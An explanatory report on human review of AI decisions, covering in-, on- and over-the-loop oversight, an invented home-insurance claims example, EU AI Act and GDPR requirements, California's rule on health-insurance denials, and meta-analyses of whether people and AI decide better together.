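# Human review of AI decisions: when it works, who should sit on the review panel, and what is known about people working with robots

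## What does it mean to have a human review an AI's decisions?

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks an AI system's output before an organisation acts on it, or soon enough afterwards to correct a mistake. It is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase older than modern AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to keep an automated system from doing unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human was the person who authorised a consequential action. In machine learning, the human was someone whose labels or corrections helped to train a model.

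Present usage mixes all three, so it is hard to know what an organisation is promising when it says that a human is in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop is the wrong picture. They trace it to engineering diagrams of remotely controlled machines, where signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to motors. A person on that circuit is in a loop, but a decision about a loan or an insurance claim uses information from many places, and nothing routinely flows back to each source. The objection seems right, but the phrase is too common to drop, and it works well enough if each version of it has a fixed meaning.

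### An insurance example

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a week on its home policies. An AI system compares each claim, with its photographs and invoices, against the policy and recommends paying or refusing. A claims assessor, an employee who knows the policies well, checks the recommendation. The assessor is the reviewer, the person who checks individual AI decisions. Replacing the AI's answer with a different one is called an override. If the AI recommends paying a claim that the policy does not cover, the insurer loses money. If it recommends refusing a valid claim, the customer goes without money that the insurer owes, and may not complain if they have never read the policy closely.

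The example is invented but resembles real practice. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, describes a system in Australia that handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. The system consists of seven AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little instruction along the way. One agent checks the customer's cover, another looks for a matching weather event, another looks for signs of fraud, and the last writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides on payment. The claim reaches that person less than five minutes after the customer submits it.

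It is less clear how common such systems are. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, which produces text or other content. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64% of the uses they reported were back-office tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices.

### In, on and over the loop

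The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on that question. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until the person approves or changes it, and Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate. With a human on the loop, the AI's decisions take effect by default, but the person can step in to stop or alter them, so the person is more like a switch. Baum and Laux place the boundary between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. If the assessor goes to lunch, all claims therefore wait at level five but go through at level six.

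In a third arrangement, the human over the loop, the person sets the system's aims and reviews its total results rather than handling single cases. At the insurer, this might be a manager who sets the largest sum the AI may pay out, lists the kinds of claim it must leave alone, and checks the refusal rate once a month. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by an expert group, have "human-in-command" as their third term. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains this as people keeping ultimate authority over the system, which is a somewhat wider idea than reviewing totals.

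If a proper check takes five minutes, approving all 2,000 claims takes about 167 hours a week, slightly more than four full-time assessors can work. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this the strongest and slowest form of control, and warn that it becomes rubber-stamping under heavy volume. Watching from on the loop saves most of those hours but depends on sustained attention, which people are bad at. Control from over the loop takes the least staff time per claim, but harm to an individual is discovered late.

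Suppose a software update causes the AI to refuse five valid storm claims a week. An assessor in the loop reads each file before the letter goes out, and so can stop the first wrong refusal. An assessor on the loop can stop it only if something draws attention to that file in time; otherwise the customer already has the refusal. The manager over the loop sees refusals rise from 200 a week to 205, or from 10% to 10.25% of claims. Chance alone moves the weekly count by more than that, so the fault could run for months, until enough customers complain. However, an assessor who reads one file at a time can't notice that the AI refuses claims from one district twice as often as similar claims from another, because that pattern is visible only in totals.

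Timing also determines what a correction can achieve. Baum and Laux distinguish live correction from periodic review and from limits set in advance. If someone at an insurer reads the system's logs every Friday, they can change how it treats next week's claims, but a claim refused on Tuesday stays refused unless someone reopens it. If the insurer holds the letters until the Friday review, the review counts as live, however slow, because it comes before the decisions take effect. One machine can combine several arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may overrule the choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

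Real insurers also mix them. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, the company's German pet insurance fully automated the processing of 49.7% of claims in 2025, and cases go to a human expert when the system is uncertain. This is routing, in which a stated rule sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. In the Australian food-spoilage project, potential refusals go to experienced claims handlers, while managers' dashboards compare the AI's output with how claims turned out. Allianz describes its oversight in general as "human-in-the-loop", but its explanation that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene fits the definition of a human on the loop given above.

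Baum and Laux argue that having a person approve every decision is not necessarily the safest arrangement. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every file is in the loop but oversees nothing, and a well-prepared on-the-loop supervisor with real power to stop the system may protect people better. *AI and Human Oversight*, by contrast, reserves on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue from definitions, not measurements, but their argument does show that knowing where the person sits in the process is little help in judging how safe the arrangement is.

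### Four settings for human involvement

Baum and Laux also note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and for a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. These people do different work, and evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other. People tend to use the term for three jobs in particular.

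The claims assessor checks individual decisions. A real customer is waiting for each one, the check has to happen within minutes or days, and it succeeds if the decision on that claim is correct.

Grading an AI system's output in a test is different from reviewing its decisions. The insurer might give an experienced assessor 500 old claims, with the AI's recommendation on each, and ask them to mark every recommendation. Nobody's payout depends on any single mark. Together, the marks give the system a score, which helps the insurer decide whether to buy it or helps the developer improve it. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues point out that people who give feedback while a system learns are part of a loop, but nobody designed that loop to provide oversight of decisions.

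A review panel is the group that decides whether the insurer should use AI on claims at all, and on which ones. It judges an AI use case, meaning one AI system used for one purpose in one organisation, both before and during the system's use. The panel may never look at an individual claim. It considers who could lose out because of the system, what the tests found and what has happened since launch, and it can narrow the use or end it. Allianz registers every use case early and assesses its risks at each stage until the company retires it. It also has an advisory board on data and AI for its top management, and it rules out some uses entirely, such as scoring people on their social behaviour.

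The fourth setting is physical. In some factories and warehouses, people work beside a collaborative robot, which is built to share a workspace with people without a fence between them. The robot might hold a part in place while the worker fastens it. The person is more a co-worker than a checker, and usually has no recommendation to approve. The things to measure are how long the job takes, how many pieces come out right, whether anyone gets hurt, and the worker's idle time, meaning time spent waiting for the robot. A worker who lifts boxes next to a warehouse robot is in this setting, but the safety operator Baum and Laux describe, who follows a fleet of such robots on a dashboard and intervenes when something looks wrong, is an ordinary human on the loop.

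One person can hold more than one of these roles, which causes problems. An assessor who must sign every claim is part of the claims process, with a queue to clear, but is also supposed to keep a critical distance from it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the software to show when the reviewer disagrees with an outside benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues see the same overlap of roles with AI agents, which ask their users for permission as they work, so the person who wants the task finished is also expected to oversee it.

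### A working definition of oversight

In 2025 a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what human oversight of AI should mean. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

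"Deliberate" oversight requires someone to give named people the job, train them for it and fit the job into the organisation. An assessor who happens to see the AI's recommendation while doing other work is not overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be "effective". The first is handover, in which a person takes over the task when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, in which the person must notice bad outputs that look like good ones. The third is synergy, in which the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that the two together do better than either could separately.

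Whether oversight reaches any of these levels depends on human, technical and organisational factors. At the insurer, the human factors include the assessor's knowledge of the policies and willingness to disagree with a machine. The technical factors include the AI's reliability and what the screen shows, such as the policy clause behind a refusal and how uncertain the system was. The organisational factors are time per file, clear responsibilities and the authority to act. Oversight can fail because of a weakness in just one of these areas, as when a skilled assessor with a good screen has only forty seconds for each claim. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

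They also divide oversight into layers. In their hospital example, an AI system looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a single patient in real time. In systemic oversight, developers and safety officers follow the system's errors over weeks and may have it retrained. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts.

The most useful part of the definition is that it judges oversight by its results, so a signature alone doesn't count as a safeguard. But this is difficult to apply. To show that harm has fallen, an organisation needs to know how much harm there would have been without the overseer, and few keep such a comparison. Baum and Laux, writing about their own similar definition, concede that there is no agreed standard for "safe enough".

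### Two yardsticks: augmentation and complementarity

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can judge a person and an AI together more exactly by measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the invented insurer and for two real experiments.

| | Insurance claims (invented) | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds in images |
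|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 55 | 81 |
| AI alone | 90 | 73 | 73 |
| Both together | 85 | 69 | 90 |

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that a person with AI does better than either one alone. The insurer has augmentation without complementarity, because the AI's help raises the assessor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the AI alone would reach 90%. Out of 2,000 claims a week, the assessor with AI gets 300 wrong, and the AI alone would get 200 wrong.

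The real figures come from one research team's experiments, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses to illustrate the difference. The paper uses the term "synergy" for complementarity. The screen layout, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both tasks. The person and the AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone with hotel reviews, and better than either alone with birds.

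The right yardstick depends on the organisation's options. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the yardstick is augmentation, since the AI cannot be used alone. Where the insurer could let the AI decide by itself, it should ask for complementarity or have a reason other than accuracy for paying the assessor. The distinction matters in practice because human-AI combinations on average do better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found.

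*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a person and an AI on a particular task and set of cases. The pair achieves it when their joint error is smaller than the error either would make alone. Their joint answer can differ from both of their separate answers. For example, if the choices are to pay in full, pay in part or refuse, an assessor inclined to refuse and an AI that recommends full payment may correctly end up at part payment.

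A yes-or-no test doesn't measure the size of the gain, and counting errors treats wrongly refusing a claim as no worse than overpaying it. Counting errors also requires knowing the right answer. This is easy for bird photographs, but for a disputed insurance claim the best available substitute may be a more senior assessor's opinion or the outcome of an appeal that most customers never make.

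## Why keep a human expert in the decision, and what does the law require?

The usual defence of human review is that people catch the machine's mistakes. There are at least five other arguments for it, and each depends on different facts, so evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

### Better decisions

An expert may know something that nobody gave the AI. A claims assessor who lives nearby may know that a street flooded because a water main burst, although the weather data show a dry night. This helps only if the assessor has the time and freedom to use that knowledge. The insurer can add causes such as burst mains to the AI's data only if it thinks of them in advance. However, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated court decisions. Once they saw a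 risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other factors. An assessor with outside knowledge may likewise attend mostly to what the AI highlights.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still catch its errors, but only if they can tell some of its wrong answers from its right ones. Green doubts that people can do this reliably. Organisations tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. Green mentions that result but cites a larger number of unfavourable studies.

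Experts who keep deciding cases also keep their skill, and may notice when an update has changed how the AI behaves. Both benefits depend on experts forming their own judgement, since routinely clicking "approve" gives them little practice. Even then, they can notice only changes that are visible in single files. An insurer that mainly wants to maintain its assessors' skill could have them decide 50 random claims a week without seeing the AI's advice. This would cost far less than reviewing all 2,000 and would let the insurer compare its assessors with the AI.

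### Values and the right to a hearing

Some choices have no right answer to check against. Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe two weeks after the policy's deadline because of a death in the family. Whether to pay depends on how strictly a company ought to treat people, which can't be determined from claims data. A person has a role here if the insurer decides such claims case by case. But discretion leaves room for prejudice as well as mercy. In US studies that Green cites, judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

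The insurer could instead write a rule on bereavement and have the AI apply it to everyone. A rule is probably better for situations that recur, but it fails in those that nobody foresaw. For this reason, Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or wholly to people, however good the algorithm is. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

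The person affected may also be owed a hearing with someone who can understand their account and change the outcome. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises writing on oversight for concentrating on whether the judge or doctor exercises sound judgement and paying less attention to whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. An assessor who silently checks a file gives that person no chance to do so, but an appeal that includes a phone call might.

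However, a right of appeal helps only those who use it. Green points out that it puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. The insurer could avoid this by phoning each customer before refusing their claim. In the invented example, that means about 200 calls a week, a tenth of the number of files in a full review.

### Who takes the blame

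Nobody can discipline or sue an AI system, so it seems sensible to make a named person answerable for each decision. This is fair only if that person controls what they answer for. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) looked at accidents in which the operators had much less control than the public supposed. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

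At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the organisation, wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

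Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although decades of research show that people handle sudden handovers badly. Because the autopilot had met this standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned under the rules.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press reported a computer error. Elish notes that the technician had no way to know, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. The cases illustrate an idea about public blame but provide little evidence about legal liability or how often this happens.

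Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An assessor who gets forty seconds per file and signs a wrongful refusal is in much the same position. The manager who chose the system and set the workload should answer for that refusal more than the assessor should.

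### Does review make bad systems acceptable?

Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules make it too easy to adopt a bad system. The article surveys 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green finds little evidence that people can perform the role that any of these documents gives them. The rules reassure legislators and the public anyway, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or drop.

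*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how the reasoning can go wrong. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

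Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks. They suggest asking whether the human is helping to train the system or deciding real cases, what effect the human has on those decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. They don't count how many claims are misleading, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. Their test would be too strict if "effect" meant only accuracy, because a person who hears appeals may be useful without making decisions more accurate.

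Banks (2026) defends human oversight in *Humans-around-the-loop* but accepts that it is unreliable. Banks thinks that both the research and the EU's rules look too narrowly at one person and one machine. In this view, a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect. An AI answer that looks certain can weaken those relationships, because staff stop asking each other for advice. The theory is plausible, but Banks doesn't report a test of it.

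Green also concedes that reviewers might do better if they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, though how far such measures could go is an open empirical question. Green doesn't propose abolishing review. Under Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. A review step that works should pass, so much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. But Green would reject some uses, such as police facial recognition, even with a perfect reviewer, because the objection is to the surveillance itself.

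### If reviewers never improve accuracy

If a fair test showed that the insurer's assessors added nothing to the AI's accuracy, their local knowledge and ability to catch errors would no longer be reasons to keep them in that system's decisions. Maintaining their skills would still be a reason, but only as a precaution, with the company paying for practice now in case the AI fails later.

The argument for a hearing would still hold, as long as the person who listens can change the decision. The argument from values would also hold, because accuracy means nothing where there is no right answer. So would the argument from accountability, but it doesn't require a check on every claim. A named manager who can restrict or stop the system provides more accountability than an assessor who can't. None of these arguments supports paying assessors to approve 2,000 files a week without speaking to a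 customer.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists decisions on public benefits, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. EIOPA describes the insurance uses in the same way. Sorting home insurance claims isn't one of them, so the invented insurer would probably not have these duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless treats routing insurance claims as a use that needs a proper analysis, and advises organisations to keep an approved note of why a system is or isn't high-risk.

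The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers the design of the system. The provider, meaning the company that develops it, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
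- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by camera. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A police force like Detroit's might therefore not need the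 second person.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. If a system on the high-risk list makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

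IAPP reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have oversight. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the competent person is. McClune writes that at many companies this person is someone they already had, including former senior staff who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

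The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were postponed because of delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

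A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A health insurer that launches a pricing tool in mid-2027 and does not change its design could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely. The amendment also weakened a general duty on organisations, which used to have to ensure that their staff were literate in AI and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

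### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and covers the invented insurer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

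The restriction covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Green observes, as do Wilson and colleagues, that an organisation can therefore escape it by adding a person to the process, however little that person does. European and British regulators have responded with guidance that token gestures and rubber-stamping don't count as human involvement.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision. An insurer whose assessors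 follow almost every AI refusal has reason to worry, although the case concerned a score from an outside company and the court set no percentage for "strongly".

### California's rule on health insurance denials

California goes further and reserves one kind of decision for professionals. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which has applied since January 2025, a health insurer may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The act doesn't reserve approvals in the same way, so it concentrates professionals' time on the decisions that could leave a patient without treatment.

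### What the laws leave unmeasured

None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate (the share of wrong AI answers that a reviewer corrects) or a maximum false override rate (the share of right answers that a reviewer changes to wrong ones). An organisation can appoint a trained person with full authority and a stop button without ever finding out whether that person improves the decisions. California requires insurers to review the AI tool's performance and outcomes periodically, but it doesn't require the same review of the physician who signs the denials.

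*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is hard to determine when oversight under Article 14 is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. The GDPR offers little help, because its oversight requirements have also been hard to test. Staying aware of automation bias is an especially weak standard, since research Green cites found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

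Regulators' guidance on the GDPR suggests monitoring how often reviewers agree with the AI, because decisions may count as solely automated if they agree too often. But the right number of overrides depends on how accurate the AI is. If it gets 90% of 2,000 claims a week right, a perfect assessor would override 200, and if it gets 99% right, only 20. An assessor who overrides 20 claims may be catching every error or missing 180, and the insurer can't tell which without a sample of claims whose correct answers it has established separately.

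## Do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

On average, experiments have found that a person and an AI together decide better than the person alone, but not better than the stronger of the two alone. Two large meta-analyses pool about 160 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. The results vary widely, but part of the variation follows a pattern.

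### The 2024 meta-analysis

For the first of the two, Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria, the main one being that a paper had to report all three measurements. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many tried several versions of a task or measured performance in more than one way.

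Each comparison was between the pair and a baseline, which was the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each difference to a common scale called Hedges' g. They divided the gap between the pair and the baseline by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary, and corrected for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the pair did worse than the baseline.

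The average g was -0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.39 to -0.07. An organisation can't tell from g alone how many extra mistakes to expect, because the number also depends on how much accuracy varies between its assessors. If the standard deviation of accuracy among the insurer's assessors is 10 percentage points, a g of -0.23 means that the pair is 2.3 points less accurate than the better partner, which is 46 extra wrong decisions in 2,000 claims. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the pair makes 23 extra wrong decisions.

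People working with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74). If the standard deviation is 10 points, that would be 128 fewer wrong decisions a week. The average may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better partner.

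### When the pair does better

The averages against the better partner differ a lot between kinds of task and between stronger and weaker AI systems.

| | Comparisons | Average g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | -0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
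| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, such as checking an insurance claim, people choose between set options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

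Who was better at the task made a larger difference. The pair usually beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the insurer's assessor does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine, which would explain why people did well with birds and badly with hotel reviews. A simpler reason may also be that ignoring a weak AI does little harm, while most departures from a much stronger AI's advice are mistakes. The experiments didn't vary the partners' relative strength at random, so other differences between the studies may contribute.

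This supports Green's doubts about asking staff to check an algorithm that predicts better than they do. But people improved most over working alone when the AI was better at the task than they were (0.74), so a hospital that has to leave the diagnosis to a doctor should still want a strong AI.

In decision tasks scored by accuracy, a person and an AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Two popular ways of trying to improve joint decisions are to show people an explanation of the AI's answer and to show them how confident it was. Neither made a significant difference on average.

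Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In one, an AI classified the images on which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to people. Together they classified 84% correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, slightly below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

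### Limits of the averages

This meta-analysis provides little evidence about current models because its newest experiment dates from mid-2023. In 65 of the comparisons, researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a real AI. The participants in 164 comparisons were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. A claims assessor with years of experience and a reputation to protect might do better, or might be less willing to change their mind.

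Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, not time, cost or the seriousness of each error. Suppose an assessor wrongly changes ten small payments but stops the insurer from refusing a valid claim for a house that burned down. Counting errors makes the assessor look harmful, although most people would want to keep the assessor. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scores that weight errors by their seriousness.

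Results also seemed to improve over time. The average difference between the pair and its better member working alone was -0.56 for papers from 2020 and -0.47 for 2021, but about zero for 2022 and slightly positive for 2023. In 2024 it was reasonable to hope that the problem was going away.

### Generative AI and the same pattern

The October 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't support that hope. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier set. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In these, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.35, interval -0.52 to -0.18). When eight experiments with unusual results were left out, the loss was smaller (g = -0.20). The intervals of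 the two meta-analyses overlap, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown.

This is good evidence that the pattern has lasted, but it isn't an independent replication because the same three researchers did both studies. In the second study, AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a different company's model check samples. That model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

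Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures. These findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

Reviews of medical studies fit the general pattern, but they add less certainty than their number suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians with a language model scored about five percentage points higher than clinicians without one. In studies that also tested the model alone, the pair didn't always outperform it. The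 2026 meta-analysis took some of its first papers from this review, so the two share evidence. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a paper's abstract posted on the HIFA health forum, describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, and junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, but the pair rarely outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone.

### How radiologists misweighed good advice

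An average can't show why a person fails to benefit from a more accurate machine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this question in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system that gives the probability of each of several conditions.

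The radiologists read each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The largest group read different patients' X-rays in each of these four setups. A second group read the same patients' X-rays in all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier advice. A third group read each case first without the AI and then with it. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference diagnoses.

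CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was near the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate. Access to the clinical history, which CheXpert wasn't given, reduced the distance between the radiologists' estimates and the reference diagnosis by 4%.

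Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers describe this with a standard model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

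Someone who reasons perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts the AI's evidence only as far as it adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was below d, and the radiologists counted the AI's evidence as if none of it overlapped with their own.

Suppose a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would triple the odds. If the prediction is based on something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If it is based only on the same shadow, they should stay at 2 to 1. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight and ignores the overlap ends up at about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

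A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, so this error alone can't make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Counting the same evidence twice can make them worse, because it leads the radiologist to change a judgment that should have stayed the same. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

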